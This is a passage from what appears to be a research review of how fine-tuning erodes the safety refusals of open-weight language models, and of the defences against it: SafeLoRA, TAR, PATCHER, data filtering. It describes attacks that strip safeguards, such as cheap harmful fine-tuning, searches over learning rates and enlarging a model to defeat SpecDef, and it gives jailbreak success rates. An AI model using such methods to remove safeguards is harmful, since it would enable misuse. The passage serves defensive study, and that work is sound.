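The effects again differed between model families in a smaller check, which used only English and Hindi and tested models with 8 and 14 billion weights. Fine-tuning made the 8-billion-weight Llama more compliant with English requests, with a larger increase after fine-tuning in English than in Hindi, but made the Qwen models less compliant.

Longer training may also change the result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on English tasks for five passes and tested them on 1,840 harmful questions. Harmful answers generally increased during the first pass or two and then decreased, and both 8-billion-weight models finished close to where they had started. Hawkins and colleagues likewise saw the largest effects after a single pass, but after five passes compliance frequently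 fell to zero, apparently because the models had stopped working properly.

Automatic judges can wrongly label broken answers as safe or unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned one Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and it then answered safety questions with single letters. Meta's Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, marked many of those letters as unsafe. The judge in the Hausa study counted gibberish as safe. A local team needs to test harmful and harmless requests in both languages, before and after fine-tuning, and have native speakers read a sample of the answers.

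### How sovereign models score

Limited evidence on finished national models points the same way. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested Typhoon, a Thai adaptation of Llama 3, and a Nordic adaptation from AI Sweden. It combined ten harmful requests with 75 jailbreak templates, for a total of 750 attacks on each model. The attacks succeeded against the original 8-billion-weight Llama 15.6% of the time, and two to three times as often against the adaptations.

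It is not clear that the adaptations were worth the weaker safeguards. Typhoon scored 45.8% on Thai exam questions, slightly below the original Llama's 47.1%, but native speakers rated its Thai as much more fluent, at 3.0 out of 5 compared with Llama's 1.0. The Nordic model did worse than the model it was adapted from on both Norwegian measures. GPT-4o, which no Thai or Nordic institution had adapted, outperformed both adapted models in their own languages.

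Chae and colleagues tested only ten underlying requests, used one attack method, and acknowledge that poorer countries are notably underrepresented in their study. The results also do not establish that fine-tuning eroded the safeguards. The documentation for Typhoon and the Nordic model describes no safety measures, so their makers may never have tried to preserve or replace Llama's refusals. A team that starts with a model that has not yet been trained as an assistant has no refusals to preserve, and must add them itself or copy them from elsewhere.

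### Safety examples in the local language

The most direct fix is to teach the model to refuse harmful requests in its users' language. In their Hausa study, Lemofouet and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 harmful requests with suitable answers by machine-translating an English collection. People then corrected 3,000 of them, restoring harmful meanings that the translation software had softened and replacing Western organisations with local ones.

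The team first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the good answers. It then tried a further stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The scores below are out of 100:

| Version | Harmless requests wrongly refused | Helpfulness on harmless requests | Language quality on harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
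| Original model | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Imitation, 3,000 corrected examples | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| Imitation, all 10,000 examples | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

Training the model to imitate all 10,000 examples gave the best balance. It learned to refuse in understandable Hausa, but it also wrongly refused about a quarter of harmless requests. DPO reduced those mistakes but ruined the Hausa again, because it rewards a model only for preferring one answer to another, even if both are badly written. The uncorrected translations were still useful for imitation, which helps teams that cannot pay people to edit everything.

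All five versions scored 100% for refusing harmful requests, so the experiment found no improvement in refusal. The judge counted incoherent answers as refusals and made other mistakes. When asked about dahu, a Hausa millet dish, the version trained on 10,000 examples described an organisation that looks after animals, and the judge rated this answer helpful and high in quality.

Results from other languages are more encouraging. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues reports a 99% reduction in toxicity for Singlish, the local form of English in Singapore. That project trained the model to imitate example answers and also used a method that needs only single answers marked good or bad, which are easier to collect than pairs of answers. But Singlish is close to English, so the model could reuse much more of its original safety training than in Hausa.

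For Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Filtering also matters when a team trains a model to copy a stronger model's refusals. In one project, training on ambiguous refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini made a model easier to jailbreak, raising the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 percentage points.

A few methods need very little local data. According to the Hausa study, Bu and colleagues transferred safety training from English to Swahili and Yoruba without example answers in either language, by training the model to represent the same request similarly whatever its language. This could be useful for languages with few paid translators, but a method that starts from English refusals will not teach a model about harms that English datasets omit.

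### Merging and other changes to the weights

Model merging can restore refusals without any new safety examples. In BYOL, the method used for Chichewa, 40% of each merged weight comes from Google's assistant model and carries the effects of its safety training. Refusals may not increase in proportion to the assistant model's share, so a team has to test them at several mixtures and accept some loss of fluency if the safest mixture is not the most fluent.

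Another approach copies only part of a safer model. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work by Shin and Hwang, who took the layers most important for safety from a model trained on a well-resourced language and transplanted them into a model specialized in a low-resource language. This improved safety on a multilingual jailbreak test and preserved scores on general tests. Liang and colleagues instead edited a small set of weights so that harmful requests in low-resource languages produced internal states closer to those produced by the same requests in English. Attacks succeeded less often across eight languages, with little effect on reasoning. Neither method requires retraining, so a team with few processors could use either.

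*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* proposes a repair that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method calculates the refusal direction from English prompts and imposes it on the model's internal activity while the model answers in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala or Hausa. This addresses the weak signal that Oppong and colleagues measured. It may also make the model refuse harmless questions, so a fair test has to count both harmless questions refused and harmful ones answered. The repair works only while whoever runs the model keeps the extra software switched on.

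### Fine-tuning methods that protect refusals

SafeLoRA is meant to prevent the damage. It compares the weights of a model before and after its training as an assistant, and takes the difference to represent the changes that matter for safety. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, it compares each correction with this difference. If a correction departs too far from it, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that matches. The method needs no safety examples or further training, but the original developer must have published both versions of the model.

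Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared it with ordinary LoRA on several tasks. For each method, the table uses the version that scored best on the task itself, which is the one a practical team would probably choose:

| Model and task | Accuracy with LoRA | Accuracy with SafeLoRA | Harmful answers with LoRA | Harmful answers with SafeLoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, school maths | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
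| Llama, 1 billion, science | 55.4% | 47.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, school maths | 72.8% | 79.1% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, science | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

On school maths, the 8-billion-weight Llama gave less than half as many harmful answers and lost less than one point of accuracy. The safest SafeLoRA version would have reduced harmful answers only from 3.2% to 2.5% and lowered accuracy by another 18 points. On science, the smaller Llama lost eight points for a modest gain in safety. One Qwen model improved in both safety and accuracy, and the other got worse in both.

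These experiments were all in English. When a model has to learn a new language, SafeLoRA might discard some of the changes that let it use that language. A team working on Hausa could check this fairly easily, because SafeLoRA adjusts a LoRA correction that has already been trained. The team can test the model on the same Hausa questions with and without the adjustment, and keep the unadjusted version if the safer one no longer works well in Hausa.

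## Training models to resist the removal of safeguards

SafeLoRA keeps a model's refusals only if the person fine-tuning the model wants to keep them. To protect refusals from someone who wants to remove them, the developer has to change the weights before publishing them, so that fine-tuning cannot easily undo the safety training. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this. Some slow down some attacks, but outside testers have found much less resistance than the methods' developers reported, and several methods make the model worse for honest users.

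### The goal in formal terms

Let θ stand for the published weights, and A(θ, D) for the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned the model on a data set D. In simplified form, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) defines the developer's problem like this:

choose θ to minimise C(A(θ, D)), subject to U(θ) ≥ u

Here C is the compliance rate on harmful requests, U is a score on ordinary tasks, and u is the lowest score the developer will accept. The developer has to choose θ without knowing D, because the attacker picks D after the release.

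Without the condition on U, a developer could easily solve the problem by replacing every weight with a random number. No realistic amount of fine-tuning would get harmful answers from the resulting model, but it wouldn't get useful answers either. Resistance to fine-tuning therefore means little unless the model also does well on ordinary tests.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) considers attackers with a budget of around 500 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. It excludes attackers who could spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since they could train their own model without safeguards. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make removing them difficult.

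The formula doesn't include how well the model learns from harmless fine-tuning, which a team in Malawi would care about most. Including this would require another condition, U(A(θ, H)) ≥ v, where H is a harmless data set, such as Chichewa questions and answers, and v is the score the team needs.

### TAR and simulated attacks

Most of the better-known defences have the developer attack its own model during training. Tamirisa and colleagues reported the first strong results for large language models with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. To protect against the recovery of dangerous knowledge, it works as follows:

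1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard that suppresses the knowledge. This safeguard does not have to resist fine-tuning.
2. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how well the attacked copy predicts dangerous text, and calculate which small changes to its weights would make it worse at this.
4. Apply those changes to the original model instead of the copy. At the same time, keep the original's predictions and internal activity on ordinary text close to what they were.
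5. Repeat for 750 rounds, with a varied set of attacks.

In step 4, TAR treats the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights and assumes that a change that helps the attacked copy also helps the original. It uses this shortcut because calculating exactly how a change to the original would carry through all 64 attack steps would take too much computation.

The results depended heavily on the measure used in step 3. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, it learned to produce an enormous error during the first few attack steps, after which the attacker recovered quickly. They got better results by making the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next word in dangerous text. With enough training, this held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps.

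They tested TAR on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 with up to 26 different attacks per subject, most of them 500 steps long. The scores below are percentages of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. Guessing would score 25% on the dangerous subjects.

| Subject | Undefended | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
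| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

An earlier method, RMU, lowered the biosecurity score to 31.2%, but the same attacks raised it back to 64.9%. TAR clearly did better, but it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points.

TAR was much less successful at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks worked on the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. In the developers' tests, resistance varied when the attacker used LoRA or used training settings unlike those in the simulated attacks.

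### How PATCHER reuses an attack

TAR is expensive because it runs new simulated attacks for every adjustment to the model. This keeps the simulated attacks short, while a real attacker can take thousands of steps. PATCHER, a method from June 2026, gets around the problem by using each simulated attack many times:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune all the copy's weights on harmful questions and answers for 300 steps.
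2. Subtract the original weights from the attacked ones. The result, δ, is the attack vector, a list of how far the attack moved each weight.
3. Train the original for 1,000 steps on harmful requests paired with safe answers, using the same δ throughout.
4. Run a new attack on the improved model and start again, for 15 rounds in all.

In step 3, the training minimises this loss:

L = α × L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L_safe(θ)

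L_safe is high when the model gives the safe answers a low probability. The first term is the loss with the attack vector added to the weights, so training lowers it by making the model refuse even after the attack. The second term trains the version that the developer will publish to refuse. The developers set α at 0.5, which gives the two terms equal importance. Setting α to 1 removed the second term, which made training unstable and could leave the model writing incoherent answers.

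Suppose the simulated attack moved one weight from 0.30 to 0.34, so the entry for that weight in δ is 0.04. If the defence training later moves the weight to 0.28, the first term uses 0.28 + 0.04 = 0.32, and there is no need to run the attack again.

PATCHER uses fifteen attacks of 300 steps each, or 4,500 attack steps, for 15,000 steps of defence training. Running a new 300-step attack for each defence step would take 4.5 million attack steps. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training on the same data, or 1.55 times as long when the attack and the defence ran at the same time on separate processors.

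A reused attack vector gradually goes out of date, because an attack on the improved model would move the weights somewhat differently. The developers derived limits on how much this matters. Let η be the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, T the number of steps in the real attack and S the number in the simulated one. The relative error in the training signal is at most:

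η × (M₋T + M₊G(T − S)) + smaller terms

M₋, M₊ and G are constants that describe the shape of the attacker's and defender's losses. Lengthening the simulated attack brings S closer to T, which shrinks the second part of the sum. When the two attacks are equally long, reusing a vector for k steps adds only about η²M₋M₊Tk. The learning rate η was 0.00001, so η² is 10⁻¹⁰.

Experiments only partly supported this. After an attack, the model complied with 8.8% of harmful requests when PATCHER reused each vector for 200 steps, 11.0% at 500 steps and 18.2% at 1,000. The main results use 1,000 steps, so a developer could probably lower this rate by running more simulated attacks. The mathematics also assumes that the real attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulated one, which no developer can count on.

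### How well PATCHER worked

The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. The team gave one copy ordinary safety training and another PATCHER. It then attacked both with 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school-maths problems. Another model, Qwen3-Max, judged the answers to 250 harmful requests and counted only those that complied completely. These are the compliance rates after the attack, in per cent:

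| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER | TAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | 56.0 | 18.2 | 91.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 37.1 | 92.1 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 71.4 | 97.0 |

PATCHER's simulated attacks also used examples from BeaverTails, though not the same ones. PATCHER worked best when the real attack resembled the simulated ones, and it barely helped against Toxic-DPO. It did somewhat better against Toxic-DPO on two other sets of harmful requests, lowering compliance from 25.2% to 15.7% and from 71.1% to 57.3%. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in every row, but a rival team had trained this version, on a model that TAR's developers had not used.

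The size of the benefit also depends on which model judges the answers. With Qwen3-Max as the judge, PATCHER reduced average compliance across three sets of requests from 51% to 21% after the BeaverTails attack, a fall of about 60%. PATCHER also came first with the four other judges the team tried, but they labelled far fewer of the ordinary model's answers as harmful, so the fall was only 22 to 27%. With DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, the average went from 21.6% to 16.9%. A student who labelled 650 answers by hand agreed fairly well with Qwen3-Max, which is limited evidence for the larger estimate because only one person did the labelling.

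PATCHER protected a bigger model less well. After the BeaverTails attack, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 complied with 56.4% of requests, compared with 90.7% with ordinary safety training. PATCHER did no better than ordinary safety training against some of the attacks that differed from the simulated ones in other ways.

PATCHER also made the model harder to trick with prompts, although it trained the model only against changes to the weights. One automated jailbreak method succeeded 15.0% of the time instead of 53.5%, and another 53.5% instead of 95.5%. This would matter to a clinic whose patients can type anything into its chatbot but cannot change the weights.

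### Why extra resistance buys so little time

A simple calculation illustrates why it is hard to keep an attacker out for long. Suppose that a model starts at some distance from the attacker's goal, that each step of fine-tuning closes 1% of the distance that remains, and that the attack succeeds once the distance is down to 0.5. After n steps:

distance = starting distance × 0.99ⁿ

A defence that pushes the starting point further away then has this effect:

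| Starting distance | Steps until the attack succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 69 |
| 2 | 138 |
| 4 | 207 |

Each doubling of the distance adds 69 steps. To resist for 1,000 steps, the model would have to start at a distance of about 11,600 and still work normally. This kind of resistance makes an attack take more steps but does not prevent it.

The attack also costs little to begin with. In the PATCHER experiments, ordinary safety training took an hour for 15,000 steps. At that speed, an attacker could run 2,000 steps in eight minutes, which would cost about 35 cents at Spheron's rental price if the team's processor was comparable to an H100. Steps cost more on a larger model, but anyone who can afford to run such a model could still afford ten times as many steps.

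A defender could try to slow the attacker down instead. If each step closed only 0.5% of the distance, a model that started at a distance of 1 would keep its safeguards for about 138 steps rather than 69, and halving the speed again would double the time again. In theory, this is much more effective than adding distance, but it works only if the attacker cannot speed up again, for instance by taking larger steps.

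These figures are only an illustration, because real fine-tuning does not close the same share of a single distance at every step. They do suggest testing any claimed defence by how the number of steps changes when the attacker is free to choose how to train.

### What TamperBench found

Developers of defences have mostly chosen their own attacks, data and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* used a common set of tests, applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of the 21 were versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 that researchers had hardened with different defences, including TAR.

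Six of the nine kinds fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Another interferes with the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing the weights. The remaining two fine-tune on harmless data, with and without LoRA, to represent an honest user who weakens the safeguards by accident.

For each pairing of a model and a kind of tampering, the team tried 40 combinations of training settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful model without reducing the model's general-knowledge score by more than 10%. The limit matters because crude tampering can damage a model so badly that it would be little help to an attacker. Without the limit, the most harmful version of one Qwen model scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%.

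Harm was scored from 0 to 1 by whether an answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective kind of tampering overall, which trains a model to comply with jailbreak prompts, produced the worst-case score for 14 of the 21. A smaller trial with larger models gave no sign that size protects them. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version under the same kind of attack.

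TAR did slightly better than the other published defences. It lowered Llama's worst-case score by 0.12, from 0.88 to 0.76, while the next best, CRL, lowered it by 0.01. But even before any tampering, TAR cut the model's score on the general-knowledge test from 0.45 to about 0.18. Part of this drop was due to formatting, because 22% of the model's answers did not give the letter of an option, as the test required. When another model graded the answers by their meaning, the score rose to 0.24, still only slightly more than half the original.

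The team also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied each to three models. They take varied approaches. Booster, for example, simulates a single attack step, and T-Vaccine trains a model to keep its internal activity steady when something disturbs it. None of the seven withstood the full set of attacks:

- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harm within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the three models.
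- T-Vaccine and CTRL reduced Llama's general-knowledge score from about 0.4 to less than 0.1, and average harm after an attack was still at least 0.70.
- TAR lowered average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The defences used the settings from their original papers, which may not suit every model, so the team also searched for better settings for Booster and a version of TAR. Harm still reached at least 0.82 every time against a strong LoRA attack.

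*TamperBench* measured whether a model would answer harmful requests, so its results tell us more about refusals than about dangerous knowledge. TAR's best original results, however, were for suppressing knowledge of subjects such as biosecurity. A model that has never learned a subject might also resist tampering better or worse than one that has learned to refuse.

### Thousands of steps or several hundred

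According to *TamperBench*, a review by Casper and colleagues found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or even tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defences resist several hundred. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) also found such defences to be weak.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, show how both figures can come from honest measurements. They fine-tuned defended Llama models on questions about dangerous biology at five learning rates and counted the steps until a model answered more than 60% correctly. At the lowest rate, the model defended with TAR never passed 60% in the full 510 steps and finished at 31%, barely above guessing. At the other four, it passed 60% after 66 to 126 steps. The undefended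 Llama, which began with more of the knowledge, took 10 to 30 steps at those four rates.

A developer who tested only the lowest rate could truthfully report that TAR had resisted more than 500 steps. At the higher rates, TAR slowed the attack by a factor of three to seven, but this would delay an attacker by only a few minutes.

Averages can mislead in the same way. A defence that holds against 90% of the settings an attacker might choose would look good on an average over many attacks. An attacker who tries 40 settings at random would still have a 98.5% chance of finding one that works, since the chance of failing every time is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. The attacker needs to succeed only once and can then share the result, so the worst case is a better guide than the average to what will happen after a release.

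### A limit on slowing the attacker

Rosati and colleagues also looked for a limit that would apply to future defences. They describe resistance as control over the speed of fine-tuning. The defender changes the weights so that the model behaves as before but takes more steps to retrain. They first built an extreme defence of this kind, called SpecDef, which hardly changed the model's scores on ordinary tests. With SpecDef at full strength, the model broke down during fine-tuning at every learning rate they tried, before it could learn anything harmful. The earlier defences they compared it with had each failed at one or more learning rates.

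They then proved that a broad class of such defences, including their own, cannot stop an attacker who understands the defence, because the attacker can restore the normal training speed by making the model larger. The extra size grows with the logarithm of the defence's strength, much as the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the starting distance in the calculation above.

In an experiment on a model with 360 million weights, the attacker had to make the model about four times larger to overcome the defence at one strength. When the defence was a hundred times stronger, the attacker needed a model about ten times the size, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. That might deter a hobbyist with one small graphics card, but Rosati and colleagues do not expect it to stop a state that wants to build weapons.

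The proof depends on some standard assumptions about how neural networks are built, and it covers only defences that work by controlling training speed, so it does not rule out other kinds. A developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data, and an attacker would then have to supply the missing knowledge rather than recover it from the model. But for defences that leave the knowledge in the model, the result makes it unlikely that a better method of controlling training speed will ever provide a guarantee.

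Rosati and colleagues still think slowing down fine-tuning is useful where nobody is attacking the model. They distinguish security, which has to withstand a determined opponent, from safety, which here means preventing accidents. A defence that any expert can undo may still keep a university from unknowingly removing a model's refusals when fine-tuning it.

### Whether resistant models can still learn from honest users

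SpecDef would be a poor choice for that university, because it blocks all fine-tuning. The model would answer questions as well as before, but nobody could improve its Hausa without first undoing the defence. Rosati and colleagues hope later versions could block only training on chosen kinds of data.

TAR is more selective, but it has other drawbacks. In *TamperBench*, the TAR model scored less than half as high as the undefended model on general knowledge, so a ministry that downloaded it would have a weaker model to adapt. TAR also trains the model to stay uncertain about text on a restricted subject, even after being fine-tuned on that text. A defence meant to stop bioterrorists might therefore also hinder a medical school that wanted to fine-tune the model on microbiology.

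PATCHER's effect on honest learning is harder to pin down. With full fine-tuning, the attacked model learned school maths about as well as the one with ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on a general set of instructions mixed with harmful examples, it scored 41.9% on a knowledge test, against 35.7% for the ordinary model. But small teams usually rely on LoRA, and there the results were worse. The table gives the percentage of maths problems solved after LoRA fine-tuning, at two ranks and two learning rates:

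| Defence | Rank 32, lower rate | Rank 32, higher rate | Rank 128, lower rate | Rank 128, higher rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary safety training | 16.0 | 9.0 | 16.0 | 10.4 |
| Vaccine | 29.1 | 22.1 | 27.1 | 25.4 |
| Booster | 8.0 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| PATCHER | 16.6 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 23.0 |

With full fine-tuning, the PATCHER model solved 29.6% of the problems. Its developers conclude that a model trained to ignore changes to its weights may not learn enough from the restricted changes LoRA makes. This is plausible, but their table doesn't support it well for PATCHER, which did at least as well as ordinary safety training in every column. The evidence is clearer for Booster, which solved at most half as many problems as the ordinary model throughout.

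Models trained with Vaccine, the method from which T-Vaccine developed, learned the most maths. But after the BeaverTails attack with full fine-tuning, they complied with 72.6% of harmful requests, compared with 56.0% for models given ordinary safety training. All of these figures come from runs that mixed harmful examples with the maths, so they are only a rough guide to what an honest team would get.

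None of these experiments taught a model a new language. The standard attack on PATCHER used only 1,000 short examples, about eight times each, whereas BYOL used hundreds of millions of tokens to improve Gemma's Chichewa. A defence that resisted all large changes would therefore block the Chichewa training well before it blocked the attack. To be useful in Malawi, a defence has to block one and allow the other based on what they teach, but fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic for both.

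A resistant model can also keep only the refusals it already has, and it may refuse few harmful requests in Hausa. PATCHER was tested on English requests, so its effect on refusals in other languages is unknown.

These methods are most promising for preventing the accidental removal of safeguards. *TamperBench* included a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. This is closer to what might happen when a team collects local text from the internet and misses some bad material. With well-chosen settings, Booster reduced harm after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, and from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama. A version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama's assistant model. Without such tuning of its settings, CRL lowered average harm after fine-tuning on entirely harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26.

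Those gains are worthwhile for a team that doesn't want to remove refusals and has no budget to restore them. But models defended with Booster, which gave the largest gains, also learned the least maths in the PATCHER tests. The two results come from different models and settings, so a better-tuned Booster might preserve refusals and still let the model learn new tasks. A developer could test this by fine-tuning the defended model on a small Hausa data set before release, then publishing how much it learned and how well it kept its refusals.

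## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

In data filtering, the developer leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. TAR and PATCHER, by contrast, are designed to prevent an attacker from accessing knowledge that a model already has.

Filtering means an attacker has to supply the dangerous knowledge as well as remove the refusals. Ten examples were enough to undo Llama-2-Chat's refusals, but that is too few to teach a model virology. Someone who strips the refusals from a filtered model gets one that will respond but lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. They then have to find the missing texts, pick out the useful ones and train the model on them. In terms of the safety gap, filtering lowers the accuracy that remains once the refusals are gone.

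### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and the same design, on different selections of text. Each model read 550 billion tokens, first general web text and then a smaller final portion with more instructional and specialist material. The team wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and keep everything else. Its full filter had two stages:

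1. **Keywords.** Llama 3.3 drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A program then searched every training document for them. About 91% of documents contained too few of the terms to raise suspicion and went straight into the training data.
2. **Classifier.** The rest went to ModernBERT, a small language model that the team had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It scored how likely each document was to contain the unwanted biology, and the team dropped those above a threshold.

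Searching for keywords takes little computation, and few documents reach the classifier, so the classifier needed only about 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost about $7,600 at Spheron's rental price.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keyword search had flagged. This removed 8.42% of the general text and 9.36% of the final portion. A milder version used the classifier on the final portion, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

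O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to biological threats. The test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, where the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

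### What it takes to put the knowledge back

The team then tried to teach the missing biology to the models trained on filtered data. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added only after training.

The result for harmless fine-tuning matters more to honest users. O'Brien and colleagues trained the same models on Wikipedia articles and retested their knowledge of biology. Circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working. The filtered models' scores did not change, because the articles did not supply what the filter had removed. A team that adapts a filtered model to Chichewa should therefore keep this safeguard without special effort, and the developer does not need to make the model hard to retrain.

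But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attack of ten thousand steps costs only about $50 in rented computing if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, but they expect suitable text to be harder to get. Building the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help to assemble something comparable.

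Nobody has measured how well papers chosen without expertise would work. If expert selection is essential, filtering is a serious obstacle for a novice, who lacks the knowledge to choose the texts. It would do little to stop a state weapons programme that employs virologists.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing factual knowledge than for preventing harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which had been trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They argue that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be abusive, or try to comply with a harmful request, without knowing any particular facts. They also added false documents about biological threats to the training data to try to confuse an attacker's model,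 but this often raised the filtered models' test scores.

### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but with a much weaker result. OpenAI says it reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful material, especially on biosecurity hazards. It also cut several biology data sets by about half.

Wallace and colleagues checked the effect of filtering by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores in general science and mathematics. OpenAI had not filtered o4-mini's biology data in the same way. After the researchers removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", and Casper and colleagues cite it as a case where filtering was ineffective.

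The likeliest reason is that halving a subject leaves most of its facts in place. Suppose that ten documents explain a laboratory technique and the developer drops each of them with a probability of one half. The chance that all ten disappear is:

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about one in a thousand

Even a filter that catches 95% of relevant documents would let at least one of the ten through 40% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.6. Small remnants can matter. For example, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from French phrases scattered through English documents. This is a good reason to filter as broadly as O'Brien and colleagues did, even though this also removes many harmless documents.

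Other differences may have contributed. The larger gpt-oss model is 17 times the size of the Deep Ignorance models, and its training in reasoning may help it work out more from the biology that remains. OpenAI tested practical skills, such as troubleshooting an experiment, as well as facts.

The comparison is weak evidence against filtering in general. O'Brien and colleagues changed only the data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models. Wallace and colleagues also describe no difference in biology data other than the halving, so their comparison cannot isolate the effect of the GPT-4o filters. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't report how much data they removed, which makes it hard to compare filters.

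Because halving the biology text made so little difference, Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker who trains gpt-oss on more such text may not gain much quickly either, which is mildly reassuring.

### Evidence from models of different sizes

No published experiment has repeated the Deep Ignorance comparison on a model near the frontier. Experiments from 2026 use smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues did, but they test each model in several sizes, so researchers can look for a trend across sizes.

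In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents about medicine with hiding only the medical words and phrases, which lets the model still learn from the rest of each document.

Filtering had more effect in larger models. With medical words hidden, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents dropped instead, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams.

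Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text it would take to restore the lost ability, and compared this with the amount needed to undo RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training. The attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo the hiding of words as to undo RMU, but only 1.5 times as many to undo the dropping of documents.

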